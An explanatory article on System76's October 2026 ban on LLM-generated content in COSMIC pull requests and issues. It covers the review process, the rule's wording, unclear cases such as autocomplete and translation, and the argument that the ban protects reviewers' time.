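# System76's ban on LLM-generated content in COSMIC pull requests

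## COSMIC and how it takes in outside code

COSMIC is a free desktop environment for Linux. System76, a US company that sells Linux laptops, desktops and servers, develops it in the open, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. Since early October 2026, contributors have had to confirm that nothing in their changes came from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that writes both on request. Whether such a rule makes sense depends largely on what happens to a proposed change and who has to read it.

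### System76, Pop!_OS and the desktop

A desktop environment is the part of the system that a person sees and clicks on. It draws the windows, lets the user move them, and supplies the panel, the dock and the settings. It usually includes a few basic programs, such as a file manager and a text editor. Linux has several desktop environments, and each distribution (a ready-to-install version of Linux with its own selection of software) has a default.

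System76 first shipped its machines with Ubuntu, Canonical's Linux distribution. *Going boldly into the COSMIC desktop environment* (Brockmeier, 2025) recounts that after Canonical gave up its own desktop, Unity, in 2017 System76 created Pop!_OS, a distribution based on Ubuntu that came with GNOME, one of the established Linux desktops. The company later wrote an extension that gave GNOME tiling, which arranges windows side by side instead of overlapping them. Because GNOME kept changing, System76 had to keep updating the extension, and it eventually decided to build its own desktop.

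System76 wrote the new desktop in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs. It built the desktop only for Wayland, the newer of the two systems Linux programs use to display windows. The company had already used the name "COSMIC" for its GNOME-based desktop. The first alpha of the Rust desktop appeared in August 2024, and the first stable release followed on 11 December 2025 as part of Pop!_OS 24.04 LTS (long-term support). Brockmeier found it usable and promising but bare in places, with very little documentation and a media player that had no playlist, which left plenty for volunteers to work on.

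In its announcement of the stable release, reproduced in *Pop!_OS 24.04 LTS released*, System76 called COSMIC "modular and composable" and invited others to build their own desktops from it. The company had given outside contributors their own section in its development notes as early as July 2024, in *COSMIC Updates (feat. Community)*.

Development has been quick since then. System76 released four versions in under ten weeks, from 1.9 on 24 September 2026 (Linuxiac, *COSMIC Desktop 1.9 Adds COSMIC Viewer, On-Screen Keyboard*, 2026) to the current version, 1.12, on 1 December (Linuxiac, *COSMIC Desktop 1.12 Released with Constellations Theme Bundles*, 2026). The current Pop!_OS, 26.04 LTS, came out on 24 November (Linuxiac, *System76 Releases Pop!_OS 26.04 LTS with an Enhanced COSMIC Desktop*, 2026). COSMIC also runs on other distributions, including Fedora, Arch Linux and NixOS.

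According to OpenNET's *Выпуск среды рабочего стола COSMIC 1.12.0* (2026), System76 publishes COSMIC's applications under the GPLv3 and its libraries under the MPL-2.0. Both licences allow anyone to use, change and distribute the code. Under the GPLv3, whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms. The MPL-2.0 applies that condition only to the files it covers, so a company could build a closed application on COSMIC's libraries.

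### The life of a pull request

COSMIC is a collection of programs, most of which have their own repository (a store of the program's files and their change history) on GitHub, a website for hosting and discussing code. One repository holds the compositor, which draws every window on the screen. Others hold the file manager, the settings application and the toolkit used to build the applications. An umbrella repository called cosmic-epoch brings the components together. By mid-2025, people had filed 663 issues there (bug reports or feature requests with no code attached) and only 5 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pop-os / cosmic-epoch issue stats*. COSMIC's pull requests go almost entirely to the separate component repositories.

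The October 2024 version of Pop!_OS's contributing guide recommends opening an issue before working on a large feature, since a change has the best chance when people have already agreed on whether they want it and how to build it. In May 2024, for example, a user asked for scrolling window management, in which windows sit on a long strip that slides across the screen. Victoria Brekenfeld, a System76 engineer working on COSMIC (Brekenfeld and Richell, *Elevating The Linux Desktop with COSMIC DE*, 2025), answered that the team was unlikely to add further window-management concepts at that stage, though it might one day provide a way for external programs to do so. Anyone who had written the feature before asking would probably have wasted the work, however good the code was.

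The contributor next makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, and edits the code there. They should then test the result. According to Pop!_OS's *COSMIC Desktop*, the introduction to the umbrella repository, the easiest way to test the whole desktop is to download the source, build it into a system extension, move that file into place, restart a service and choose COSMIC at the login screen. This first requires installing more than twenty tools and libraries. None of this is hard for an experienced Linux user, but it takes an afternoon the first time, and until recently contributors also had to learn Rust and find their way around unfamiliar code.

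Then the contributor opens the pull request. GitHub shows the maintainers, who can accept or reject changes, which lines the contributor added or removed, next to a written description. The description box is pre-filled with the pull request template. According to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026), contributors to COSMIC use the template to confirm the new line about LLMs, and also that they understand the change, can respond to review comments, have tested the work and certify it under the Developer Certificate of Origin.

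On many projects, a server now builds the changed program and runs its automatic tests. The *Guidelines for Contributors* for Mbed TLS, a cryptography library, require a pull request to pass these tests and get approval from at least two trusted reviewers before it is merged. Automatic tests are good at catching code that does not compile or that breaks behaviour that already has a test. They are less helpful with many of the problems that occur on a desktop. COSMIC 1.12, for example, fixed a flickering panel and crashes when a monitor woke up, and added safeguards against truncated copies in the file manager. To find such faults before users do, somebody generally has to run the program on real hardware or read the code closely.

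Under the Pop!_OS guide, every pull request needs approval from two teams. The engineering team checks the quality of the code and whether it fits the architecture, and the quality assurance team checks that the result is stable and sensible to use. A change that users will notice, such as a new control in a window, may also need approval from the user experience team. Reviewers can ask for revisions, and contributors should usually expect this. Solus' *Submitting a Pull Request for Review*, written for newcomers to that Linux distribution, calls such requests normal. The contributor updates the code in the same pull request, and the reviewers read it again. This can repeat several times until a maintainer merges the change into the main code or closes the pull request without merging it.

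System76's server builds the main branch of every repository every 15 minutes and puts the packages into a staging area. Releasing them to users takes one more pull request, which updates a list of package versions. Once that list changes, the server publishes the new packages automatically. Pop!_OS users typically get an updated component before System76 tags it as part of a numbered COSMIC version. Review before the merge is therefore the main point at which anyone closely examines an outsider's code.

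### How many reviewers, how many pull requests

The guide doesn't say how many people are on the three teams that share this work. System76's GitHub page, *Pop!_OS*, listed 335 repositories in March 2026, many of them unrelated to COSMIC. The ten most recently updated, nearly all of them COSMIC components, had a total of 223 open pull requests, 77 of them for the compositor, and 1,883 open issues. The pull requests make a long queue for one company's desktop team, though some are waiting for their authors to revise them and others have gone stale.

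The rate at which issues and pull requests arrive is easier to estimate, because GitHub numbers them in a single sequence within each repository. Pop!_OS's *Issues* shows that the compositor's repository had reached 493 on 20 May 2024, and the notes for version 1.12 include a merged pull request numbered 3056. That is about 2,560 new items in two and a half years, or about 85 a month. For the settings application, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pop-os/cosmic-settings issues and pull requests* shows 771 in November 2024, and the sequence had passed 2270 by version 1.12, or about 60 a month. These figures include bug reports as well as code, and the bug reports may well be the larger part, but someone at System76 has to deal with both.

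COSMIC's own developers also submit their changes as pull requests. Changes from people who know the code well tend to be merged, and fairly quickly. One COSMIC developer, with the account name wash2, had opened 742 pull requests by November 2025, about 40 of them in other projects. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / wash2 issue stats* counts 687 of the 742 as merged, with an average of five days until a pull request closed.

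Small contributions fared well too, at least at that time. COSMIC's media player had received 82 pull requests from 35 people by mid-2025, and the maintainers had merged 73 of them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pop-os / cosmic-player issue stats*. The 35 include System76's own staff, so the share merged from outside contributors alone could be lower. The count also doesn't distinguish between small and large changes. The two newest pull requests to the settings application in November 2024 both dealt with the wording of the interface, and one of them updated the Chinese translation. A reviewer can accept a change like that in a few minutes, but a rewrite of how the compositor tiles windows would take longer to review.

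Other projects, like COSMIC, find that review capacity is scarce. Mbed TLS describes its reviewers' time as its most common bottleneck. Godot Engine (2026), the project behind a widely used tool for making video games, calls pull request review its largest bottleneck.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

One line of COSMIC's template concerns the law. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a short standard statement in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* gives the full text, which is the same for every project that uses it. The contributor certifies that one of three things is true:

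- The contributor created the code "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- The code builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, carries a suitable open source licence, and that licence allows the contributor to submit it with modifications.
- Somebody else who made the same certification handed the code over, and the contributor has not altered it.

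The contributor does not have to say which of the three applies. In a final clause, the contributor agrees that the contribution and the name attached to it will stay public indefinitely.

If a programmer copied a function from a former employer's private code into COSMIC's file manager, the certification would be false because the programmer would have no right to put that function under the GPLv3. System76 would then be distributing another company's code. The DCO came out of a roughly similar situation. In the early 2000s, the SCO Group claimed in court that Linux contained its code without permission. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, responded with a procedure that recorded each contributor's assurance and made it possible to trace who had submitted what.

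The Linux Foundation stresses that the DCO is a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. Contributors normally make the statement by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to each change. Software can check that the line is there before a maintainer merges the change, but it cannot check that the statement is true, and in most cases neither can the maintainer. The DCO therefore relies on trusting the named contributor. People disagree about how its wording applies to code that an LLM wrote.

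### What coding agents changed

All of these arrangements developed when writing a change took its author considerable time. A coding agent is an LLM set up to carry out a programming task itself by reading files, editing them and running tests. In late 2026, such agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they can do so even if the person instructing them has never read the repository and doesn't know the programming language. In October 2025, Saffron (2025), in *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome*, had already pointed out that one person can produce several prototypes that solve the same problem in completely different ways. ("Slop" is maintainers' term for low-quality AI-generated submissions made with little human effort or understanding.) A stranger to COSMIC can therefore describe a feature in a sentence or two and within minutes have a large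 pull request ready, with a fluent description of code they may not have looked at.

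## What the rule says and what it replaced

Before October 2026, contributors to COSMIC could submit AI-generated code. Linuxiac reports that they had to disclose it and understand what they submitted. The new rule bans AI-generated code even when it is disclosed.

### The practice in August 2026

In August, when the disclosure rule still applied, a contributor whom Linuxiac calls "Jacob Gkau" said that COSMIC was already rejecting most large LLM-written pull requests, especially those with copyright problems or code that would be hard for other people to understand and change later.

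"Gkau" comes from jacobgkau, the user name of Jacob Kauffmann, a quality assurance engineer at System76, on Debian's code-hosting site, Salsa. GitHub labels the same account a member of the organisation in HappyGelo05's *Happy gelo05 create app management* (2025), a pull request to the Pop!_OS help pages. Quality assurance has to approve every pull request, so the remark about rejections came from someone close to the decisions.

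Kauffmann's remark was about most large pull requests. In August, a short LLM-written fix, disclosed as such, presumably still had a fair chance of being merged. The ban therefore changes more for small contributions than for large ones. Reviewers would probably have refused 2,000 generated lines anyway, though only after looking at them. They might have merged ten good generated lines, which contributors now can't submit.

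An earlier version of the Pop!_OS contributing guide had no clause on AI at all.

### The new template

Linuxiac reported the change to the pull request template on 2 October 2026. A contributor now has to confirm that:

- the pull request contains no LLM-generated content, including code, comments and descriptions;
- they understand the changes they are submitting;
- they can respond to review feedback;
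- they have tested their work;
- they certify it under the Developer Certificate of Origin.

Pixel Magazine's *COSMIC proíbe código de IA enquanto GNOME discute relatórios* (2026) quotes the first item in English, using The Register's wording. The contributor declares, "I have not included any LLM (also known as AI) generated content". The sentence then lists code, comments and descriptions after the word "including", so they are examples and not a complete list. Documentation, which Pixel Magazine counts among the forbidden material, would also fall under "content".

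The word "any" sets no minimum size, so one generated comment is enough to make the confirmation false. By contrast, GNU's compiler project, GCC, refuses only significant AI-generated changes, according to OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026).

The confirmation also covers only what is in the pull request, not how the contributor worked. Some projects go further. *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) quotes the policy of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, which bans any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools. Chimera Linux bars anyone it finds using LLMs from contributing again. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain COSMIC's code and then writes a change alone could violate either policy, but can truthfully sign COSMIC's confirmation.

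The other four items don't mention LLMs, but they would already exclude much AI slop, because a person who pastes in an agent's output without reading it can't honestly claim to understand it. Among people who answer truthfully, the first item therefore mostly affects careful contributors who used an LLM, read and tested the result, and could defend it in review. Under the disclosure rule, these contributors had the best case for having their work considered.

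A pull request without the confirmation "may be closed", in Linuxiac's words. Maintainers can spot an unticked line in seconds and close the pull request without opening the code, but a false confirmation is much harder to catch. If a newcomer overlooked the line, they can instead ask them to add the confirmation.

System76 changed the template in cosmic-epoch, the umbrella repository, which receives very few pull requests. GitHub fills in the description box from the template of the repository that will receive the change, or from a default that the account's owner has set for all its repositories, so a template in cosmic-epoch alone would not appear to somebody changing the compositor. System76 nevertheless appears to mean the rule for the component repositories too. The title of the Reddit thread that OpenNET links to mentions COSMIC "projects", and System76 named one exception, which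 would be pointless if the rule applied only to the umbrella repository.

### The Pop!_OS rule and a deleted sentence

System76 made a matching change to the Pop!_OS guidelines, and OpenNET reported both changes on 3 October. Gloor quotes the Pop!_OS rule: "Content generated by any LLM (also known as AI) may not be contributed". It covers issues as well as pull requests in Pop!_OS projects and, like the COSMIC rule, specifically mentions code, comments and descriptions.

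Including issues extends the rule considerably. An issue carries no code, so this part of the rule covers prose, and it bars a bug report written by a chatbot even if the bug is real. "Pop!_OS projects" most naturally includes COSMIC, since its repositories are in the same GitHub account as the rest of Pop!_OS, and OpenNET describes the two changes together as a ban on generated content in both changes and issue reports. However, a person who reports a COSMIC bug never sees the pull request template, so they could easily break the rule without knowing about it.

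Some people who accept bans on generated code still object to bans on generated text in issues. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a post on GNOME's blog site, argues that refusing bug reports makes the software worse. Its author does not object to a project refusing LLM-written code, but thinks such a ban is probably unwise.

According to OpenNET, the first version of System76's new text also allowed the use of AI for research, testing and similar tasks. System76 had deleted that note by the time OpenNET's report appeared on the evening of 3 October. The deletion was an edit to the Pop!_OS guidelines, not to COSMIC's template.

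The remaining Pop!_OS rule forbids people only from contributing generated content. Deleting the permission removed a reassurance but didn't prohibit anything new. People can still ask an LLM where the file manager handles copying, or have an agent run the program and look for crashes, as long as they keep generated text and code out of the issue or pull request.

System76 may have cut the note because it was redundant, or because contributors might have stretched "similar tasks" to cover nearly anything. In either case, nothing of substance changed. But if the company wanted to stop endorsing any use of AI, a contributor who mentions having used an LLM for research might get a less friendly reception, even though the rule still allows it. Five days after OpenNET reported the deletion, Pixel Magazine told readers that using AI to learn, try out solutions or hunt for bugs was acceptable. That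 is a sound reading of the remaining text, but a contributor who relied on it could no longer quote System76 in support.

The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026. Gloor checked the policies again on 30 November and added Pop!_OS to the list, which now has seven Linux distributions. The listing does not describe everything in Pop!_OS, because the rule governs what people submit to System76's projects and a distribution consists largely of software from elsewhere. Gloor warns that Linux itself is not free of AI-written code.

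### The exception for cosmic-flatpak

One repository, cosmic-flatpak, works differently. Flatpak is a format for packaging Linux programs so that the same package can run on many distributions. Each program runs in a sandbox, which limits the files, devices and services it can reach. A Flatpak manifest specifies where to find the program's source code, how to build it and which permissions the program gets.

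The code itself usually stays somewhere else. Flathub, the main public Flatpak store, asks open source developers to publish their programs in a form that a manifest can easily fetch and others can verify, such as a tagged release or an archive on a well-known host. System76 also has a smaller collection. Pop!_OS's *COSMIC Flatpak Repository* describes its contents as applets (small programs in the desktop's panel) and other packages unsuitable for Flathub, and asks developers of full applications to try Flathub first.

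Outside developers own and maintain these applets. OpenNET explains that each project manages its own manifest, which points to code in the project's repository, and that users install the applets from the COSMIC Store, the desktop's software catalogue. System76 therefore has to check the manifest in a pull request to cosmic-flatpak, but the applet's author has to maintain the code and fix it if it breaks.

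System76 can usefully check how much damage an applet could do. A weather applet needs the network, but if its manifest also asks for access to the user's whole home folder, a bug or a malicious update could expose private documents. A reviewer can spot that request in the manifest without reading the applet's code. Flathub's reviewers do a similar check. According to Flathub's *app safety layered approach source to user*, a program should have the narrowest permissions with which it still works, and the submitter has to justify any broad permission built into the package. The reviewers can ask for changes or reject the submission.

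System76 bans LLM-generated code from the programs its own team has to review and maintain, but an applet written entirely by an LLM can still reach COSMIC users through the desktop's own store without breaking the rule. This fits the explanation from Jeremy Soller of System76, who told contributors that the main problem was extra review work.

### Six cases

The wording is clear in some situations and leaves others to the contributor's conscience. If someone asks a chatbot for a function that sorts files by date and pastes the answer into COSMIC's file manager, the pull request clearly includes LLM-generated code. The contributor can't truthfully sign, even if they read the function, tested it and could explain every line. Renaming the variables wouldn't help, since most of the content would still be the model's.

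The rule is harder to apply if the contributor studies the chatbot's answer, closes the window and writes a new version from memory. People learn from textbooks and other people's code in the same way, and the result is ordinarily their own work, but a short function may come out almost identical to the chatbot's. COSMIC's wording includes no test for when learning becomes copying. The distribution Nura, formerly postmarketOS, bans contributions "fully or in part created by generative AI", as Gloor quotes it, so a mixture clearly counts. COSMIC's "any" probably covers mixtures too, but it doesn't settle whether a rewrite from memory is allowed.

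Read literally, the confirmation conflicts most with common habit on single-line autocomplete. Code editors have long completed variable and function names from a list, which takes no LLM and so isn't covered. GitHub Copilot and similar tools use an LLM to suggest the rest of a line, or several lines. Even a short line from Copilot is LLM-generated code, so under the confirmation as written, a contributor should switch the tool off before working on COSMIC.

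Many programmers wouldn't think of accepting AI autocompletions as submitting generated content. When developers of KDE, another Linux desktop, debated a stricter policy in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools* (2025), Jin Liu asked whether it would cover Copilot. Liu estimated that Copilot typed about 70% of their code and commit messages, and accepted a suggestion only when it exactly matched what they already had in mind. Liu saw no difference between this and traditional autocompletion or Chinese input software. The comparison is somewhat persuasive if the programmer had already decided on the line. It is less so if they only recognised the suggestion as good, and nobody else can tell which happened.

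Other projects have answered Liu's question explicitly. GNOME's rules for extensions permit AI for learning and code completion, according to It's FOSS's *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions*. The distribution aerynOS names Copilot among the tools whose output it refuses. COSMIC has done neither, so some contributors will probably accept a few AI suggestions and sign in good faith.

COSMIC's confirmation expressly includes descriptions and has no exemption for translation. If a contributor writes a description in Portuguese and asks a chatbot to translate it into English, the English text is LLM-generated, so the rule excludes it even though the ideas are the contributor's. That may not be what System76 was worried about. The wording is unclear about translation programs that don't use an LLM. Their output isn't "LLM" content, but the phrase "also known as AI" could be read to include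 it, and a contributor using a translation website may not know what kind of system runs it.

A project can easily state whether contributors may use AI to translate their writing into English. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* criticises one policy for its strictness, but even that policy allows AI used purely to translate issues and comments into English. KDE, by contrast, tells participants in Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings new people into open source, that it would prefer to talk to a human being even if that person's English is not proficient, as quoted in a forum post in *How much vibe coding is being used*. For COSMIC contributors, the safe choice is to write in simple English, even with mistakes.

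Pop!_OS asks volunteers to submit translations of the desktop itself through Weblate, a website for translating software. They don't fill in GitHub's description box there, so they don't see the confirmation, even though a menu machine-translated into Polish would be generated content by any ordinary definition.

A contributor can truthfully give COSMIC's confirmation when an LLM found a bug but a person fixed it by hand. If an agent notices that the file manager can lose data when a disk fills up, and the contributor checks this, writes the fix and describes it in their own words, the pull request contains no LLM-generated content. The contributor doesn't need the deleted note about research and testing, though it would have made this explicit.

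Somebody who finds a serious bug may well want to open an issue before fixing it. Pasting the agent's analysis into that issue would break the Pop!_OS rule, but reporting the bug in their own words would not. That is easy with a simple crash. If the bug is a subtle security flaw, however, the person may not understand the analysis well enough to restate it, and then the rule can keep a real flaw from reaching the people who could fix it. Pixel Magazine describes a debate within GNOME over this point, in which some participants want an exception for vulnerability reports that an AI put together.

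Automated tests are code, so if a contributor includes an LLM-written test in a pull request, the confirmation is false, even if every line of the feature being tested is handwritten. Maintainers have to review tests and keep them working as the program changes, so there is no obvious reason to treat them differently from other code. Contributors may still mistake an LLM-written test for a permitted use of AI, particularly if they remember the deleted note.

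A contributor may still ask an LLM for a throwaway test, run it locally and delete it, since nothing generated enters the pull request. It is less clear whether this satisfies the template's separate requirement that contributors confirm they tested the change. An agent can now build a program, run it and report that everything passed without its user's involvement. A contributor who only read that report would be stretching the claim to have tested the change, and could overlook desktop faults, since automatic tests miss many of them.

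Neither the confirmation nor the Pop!_OS sentence exempts System76's own developers. Read literally, the rule applies to them as it does to outside contributors. It also provides no way to get special permission. By contrast, the NetBSD project, which makes a separate open source operating system, presumes LLM-generated code to be "tainted" but lets its core team approve it in writing beforehand, Gloor reports.

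As written, the rule applies to employees, though its purpose fits them less well. OpenNET reports that System76 wants to keep its reviewing time for its main contributors and experienced developers as newcomers submit more AI-generated work. An employee knows the code, will still be there when it breaks and can answer a colleague's questions the same day. A pull request without the required confirmation "may" be closed, so a maintainer could leave a colleague's open. System76 can also change the rule, or waive it for an employee who wants to use an agent on COSMIC.

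## The case for a ban to protect reviewers' time

### System76's reasons

System76's stated reasons for the ban concern outsiders, not employees. Linuxiac reports that Soller said the main reason was the extra review work for the COSMIC team, which was getting more pull requests from first-time contributors who used LLMs. Many of these were unplanned, presumably meaning that nobody had discussed them with the team beforehand, and few were accepted.

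When reviewers spend an afternoon on a feature that COSMIC doesn't want, a developer who has already fixed ten bugs in the compositor has to wait for a review of the eleventh fix. OpenNET reported that System76 wants to keep reviewing time for such developers.

A project can ban LLM-generated contributions to protect reviewers' time without having a low opinion of AI. Linuxiac writes that System76's policy is meant to keep reviewing manageable, not to oppose AI tools in general. Other projects show this more clearly. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects with bans. One of them is awesome-claude-skills, a directory of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude models. Its maintainers obviously like LLMs, but they refuse pull requests explicitly generated with AI "due to the influx of PRs". Meilisearch, a search engine with AI features, bans generated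 content only in external contributions, which presumably leaves its staff free to use it.

### Effort as a filter

Changing COSMIC used to take enough work to put off most people with a passing idea. Those who went through with it had usually run the program, understood at least part of it, and cared enough to answer questions. The effort limited the number of pull requests and gave reviewers some evidence about the author. But it was a crude filter that let through plenty of bad handwritten code and kept out people who had good ideas but no time to learn Rust.

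With a coding agent, someone with a passing idea can skip nearly all of that work, but the reviewer can't. The Godot game engine project says that pull requests now take less effort to make, so more of them arrive, while the work of reviewing each one and the number of available reviewers have stayed the same. Godot already had too few reviewers, and says it had managed to ignore the problem until AI made it worse.

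LLMs also remove some of the clues that let reviewers dismiss careless work quickly. A hasty handwritten change often looks hasty. The developers of Servo, a web browser engine, complain in a policy quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) that AI tools make it easy to generate plausible-looking code in bulk. The contributor often hasn't tested or understood the code, and it doesn't work properly. Servo's reviewers had relied on contributors to test their code before submitting it.

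Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, which develops the programming language Zig, describes a similar mixture in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Cro says Zig received some LLM-written changes that didn't compile and some first pull requests that were 10,000 lines long. Reviewers can reject both quickly. Others looked fine, and some of the contributors expressly denied using an LLM. It became clear only in the later discussion that the contributor was passing the reviewers' questions to a model and pasting back answers full of mistakes. These pull requests probably take the most reviewing time, because the reviewer has already read the code, written comments and waited for replies.

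Agents have improved since Cro wrote in April 2026. They can compile and test their own code, so less of the code that projects receive should now fail immediately. That helps reviewers if the remaining code is good, but if it is only good enough to pass the tests, they lose a quick way to reject it.

### Reviewing as an investment

Cro notes that a maintainer could often make a change faster than they could help a newcomer get it right, so reviewing a first pull request tends to take more time than it saves, even when the author wrote every line by hand. Projects do it anyway because some newcomers come back, need less help each time and eventually take over whole areas. Zig's cryptography library, for example, owes much to the contributor Frank Denis. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because the project bets on the person, not on the contents of the first pull request.

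If the newcomer hands the reviewer's comments to an agent, the pull request may well improve, but the newcomer may learn little. Godot makes the same complaint and adds that this is demoralising. Reviewing is tedious, and many volunteers put up with it because they are teaching somebody who might one day review code too.

People who use LLMs can also learn a codebase. Cro accepts that a valid contributor could in theory use one, but thinks it irrational for Zig to bet on such people when it can choose from a large pool of others who don't carry this risk. The argument depends on having that pool, so a small project with three pull requests a month couldn't be so choosy. COSMIC probably has more willing contributors than its reviewers can handle, judging by its long queue of open pull requests, though its own staff wrote some of those.

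Cro gives the same answer to people who say a ban is pointless because nobody can tell whether an LLM wrote something. In Cro's view, the purpose of the policy is to decide whom to invest in. A contributor who hides their LLM use but understands the code, answers questions well and keeps coming back takes up no extra reviewing time. If a contributor doesn't understand the code, reviewers will generally find out over several rounds of discussion. This is a fair answer in the long run, but reviewers still lose the hours they spend before finding out.

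### Why disclosure was not enough

Under COSMIC's disclosure rule, reviewers knew where the code came from, but they still had to read it to learn whether it worked, fitted the architecture and was maintainable. If anything, a careful reviewer would read disclosed code more slowly, since they couldn't assume the contributor had thought about each line.

Reviewers could have saved time by leaving pull requests that disclosed LLM use until last, or by closing them after a glance, but this would have penalized honesty, since contributors who didn't disclose their LLM use would have been reviewed as usual. A project that closes most disclosed LLM work on sight also has something close to a ban, but contributors find out only after doing the work.

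Godot combined a ban on fully AI-generated content with a requirement that contributors disclose any AI assistance, as one of its maintainers explains in the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*. The project was still overwhelmed, and it announced stricter rules in 2026.

The obvious alternative is to judge each pull request by its quality, regardless of how the author produced it. This is fairer to good contributors, but it takes the most time, because reviewers have to read the code to judge its quality. Rejecting a pull request on quality also invites an argument. The contributor can spend a few minutes with an agent fixing the faults the reviewer named, then ask for another review.

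Case-by-case judgement is also hard to apply evenly. Before the Rust project had a policy on LLMs, its moderators could point to a general line, "Empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs". Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) says that enforcement was inconsistent and that the rules weren't published anywhere. In practice, nearly anything was acceptable unless it was obviously horrible. Rust responded with a stricter written policy that stops short of a total ban, so its experience supports a clear public rule more than it supports COSMIC's ban.

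Still, a flat ban is about as clear as a rule can be. If the contributor admits that an LLM wrote part of the change, or leaves out the confirmation, a maintainer can close the pull request without judging the code or knowing the component. The busiest expert on the compositor doesn't need to be involved.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one month at a project that receives pull requests from newcomers using LLMs and from regular contributors.

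| | Newcomers using LLMs | Regular contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 40 | 10 |
| Review time for each | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total review time | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Share accepted | 5% | 80% |
| Changes merged | 2 | 8 |
| Review hours per merged change | 10 | 1.25 |

The reviewers spend two-thirds of their time on the newcomers, who contribute a fifth of the merged changes. If the reviewers had only 20 hours a month instead of 30 and took everything in order of arrival, they would merge between six and seven changes on average and leave about a third of the regulars' work waiting. If the newcomers' LLM pull requests stopped coming, they could merge all eight of the regulars' changes in 10 hours and have 10 left over.

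The bottom row, review hours per merged change, is the time per pull request divided by the share accepted, so the number of pull requests doesn't affect it. The result is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 hours for the newcomers and 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 hours for the regulars. If reviewers used AI to halve their time on both groups, both figures would halve and the whole queue would take only 15 hours, but the newcomers would still require eight times as many review hours per merged change.

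At half an hour of review each, the project would have to accept 40% of the newcomers' pull requests, instead of 5%, for them to match the regulars' 1.25 hours per merge. If it still accepted only 5%, a reviewer would have to deal with each one in under four minutes. The newcomers would also match the regulars at 15 minutes each and 20% accepted. If they did better than any of these combinations, the ban would turn away pull requests that made better use of the reviewers' time than the regulars' do.

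The acceptance rate might rise quickly as models improve. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had a similar problem with AI-written bug reports, which were easy to produce but time-consuming to answer because so many were plausible but wrong. Willison quotes Mozilla as saying that this changed a lot within a few months, partly because the models got better and partly because Mozilla learned to steer them and filter out the noise. But Mozilla did the filtering itself, whereas a stranger using an agent may leave it to the reviewer.

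Better models also don't help much with changes the team doesn't want, such as scrolling window management in 2024. If most of the rejections Soller had in mind were of this kind, the acceptance rate will stay low until contributors ask first. Soller's reported remarks don't include a rate, and measurements from other projects can only suggest what COSMIC's might be.

The table also leaves out what happens after the first pull request, which Cro considers the main point. Suppose ten newcomers each submit a pull request they wrote by hand, and reviewers spend an hour and a half on each and accept three. That is 5 hours per merge, four times the regulars' figure, so on this measure alone a project should turn away all newcomers. But if just one of the ten becomes a regular and submits 20 more changes, with the same review time and acceptance rate as other regulars, the group's average falls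 to about 1.8 hours per merge.

The same is true of the newcomers who use LLMs. If one of the 40 stays and contributes 20 more changes, the group's average falls from 10 hours to about 2.2. The case for the ban therefore depends heavily on whether people who start with an LLM are much less likely to stay and learn. Cro and Godot both think so, and their reasons are plausible, but they are drawing on their experience as maintainers and give no figures.

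### Redox OS and Godot

Soller also founded Redox OS, an operating system written in Rust, and leads its development. Redox banned LLM contributions about half a year before COSMIC did. Phoronix's *Redox OS Establishes AI Policy To Forbid Contributions Made Using LLMs* (2026) dates the change to the project's March status report, and Open Source Says No confirmed in October that the ban was still in place.

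OSNews' *Redox OS Archive* quotes the policy, which is "not open to discussion". Maintainers immediately close anything "clearly labelled as LLM-generated", including issues and the descriptions of proposed changes. The project bans anyone who tries to get around the rule.

This is harsher than COSMIC's template, under which a pull request without the confirmation "may" be closed, and it suits the aim of saving time very well. Maintainers don't have to investigate, because they act on the contributor's own label, and they don't have to defend the rule to each person it affects. However, the quoted policy gives no reasons, and a project that objected to LLMs on principle could have written the same words.

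In August, System76 was still accepting disclosed LLM code, months after Soller's other project had stopped. If System76 had simply been following Soller's general view of AI, it could have adopted the ban in the spring. The delay is consistent with the growing workload being the deciding factor, though System76 may have had other reasons to wait.

Godot took a different approach, announcing limits on newcomers as well as on AI. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission from maintainers before submitting a new feature or a significant refactoring (reorganising existing code without changing its behaviour). Newcomers can start with bug fixes and documentation, which helps them learn the code and lets maintainers get to know them.

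Godot's announced AI rules are a little looser than COSMIC's. Contributors must write all substantial code themselves, but they may use AI for menial things such as code completion if they disclose it. Godot also forbids AI-generated text in conversations with maintainers but accepts machine translation of something a person wrote. It automatically bans anyone who uses autonomous agents or "vibe coding", having an LLM write the code without paying much attention to it.

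### Limiting newcomers or size instead

Soller complained about first-time contributors and unplanned changes, so a critic can fairly ask why System76 didn't restrict those directly. The Pop!_OS contributing guide only recommends opening an issue before starting a large feature, and System76 could have made that compulsory. It could also have capped the length of a newcomer's first few pull requests, or allowed each newcomer only one open pull request at a time.

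A maintainer or a simple program can check such limits in seconds, because GitHub shows how many lines a change has and how many pull requests its author has already had merged. Nobody can check as easily whether an LLM wrote a function. The limits would also stop large handwritten features that nobody asked for, which waste as much of a reviewer's time as generated ones, and they would let experienced contributors keep using agents.

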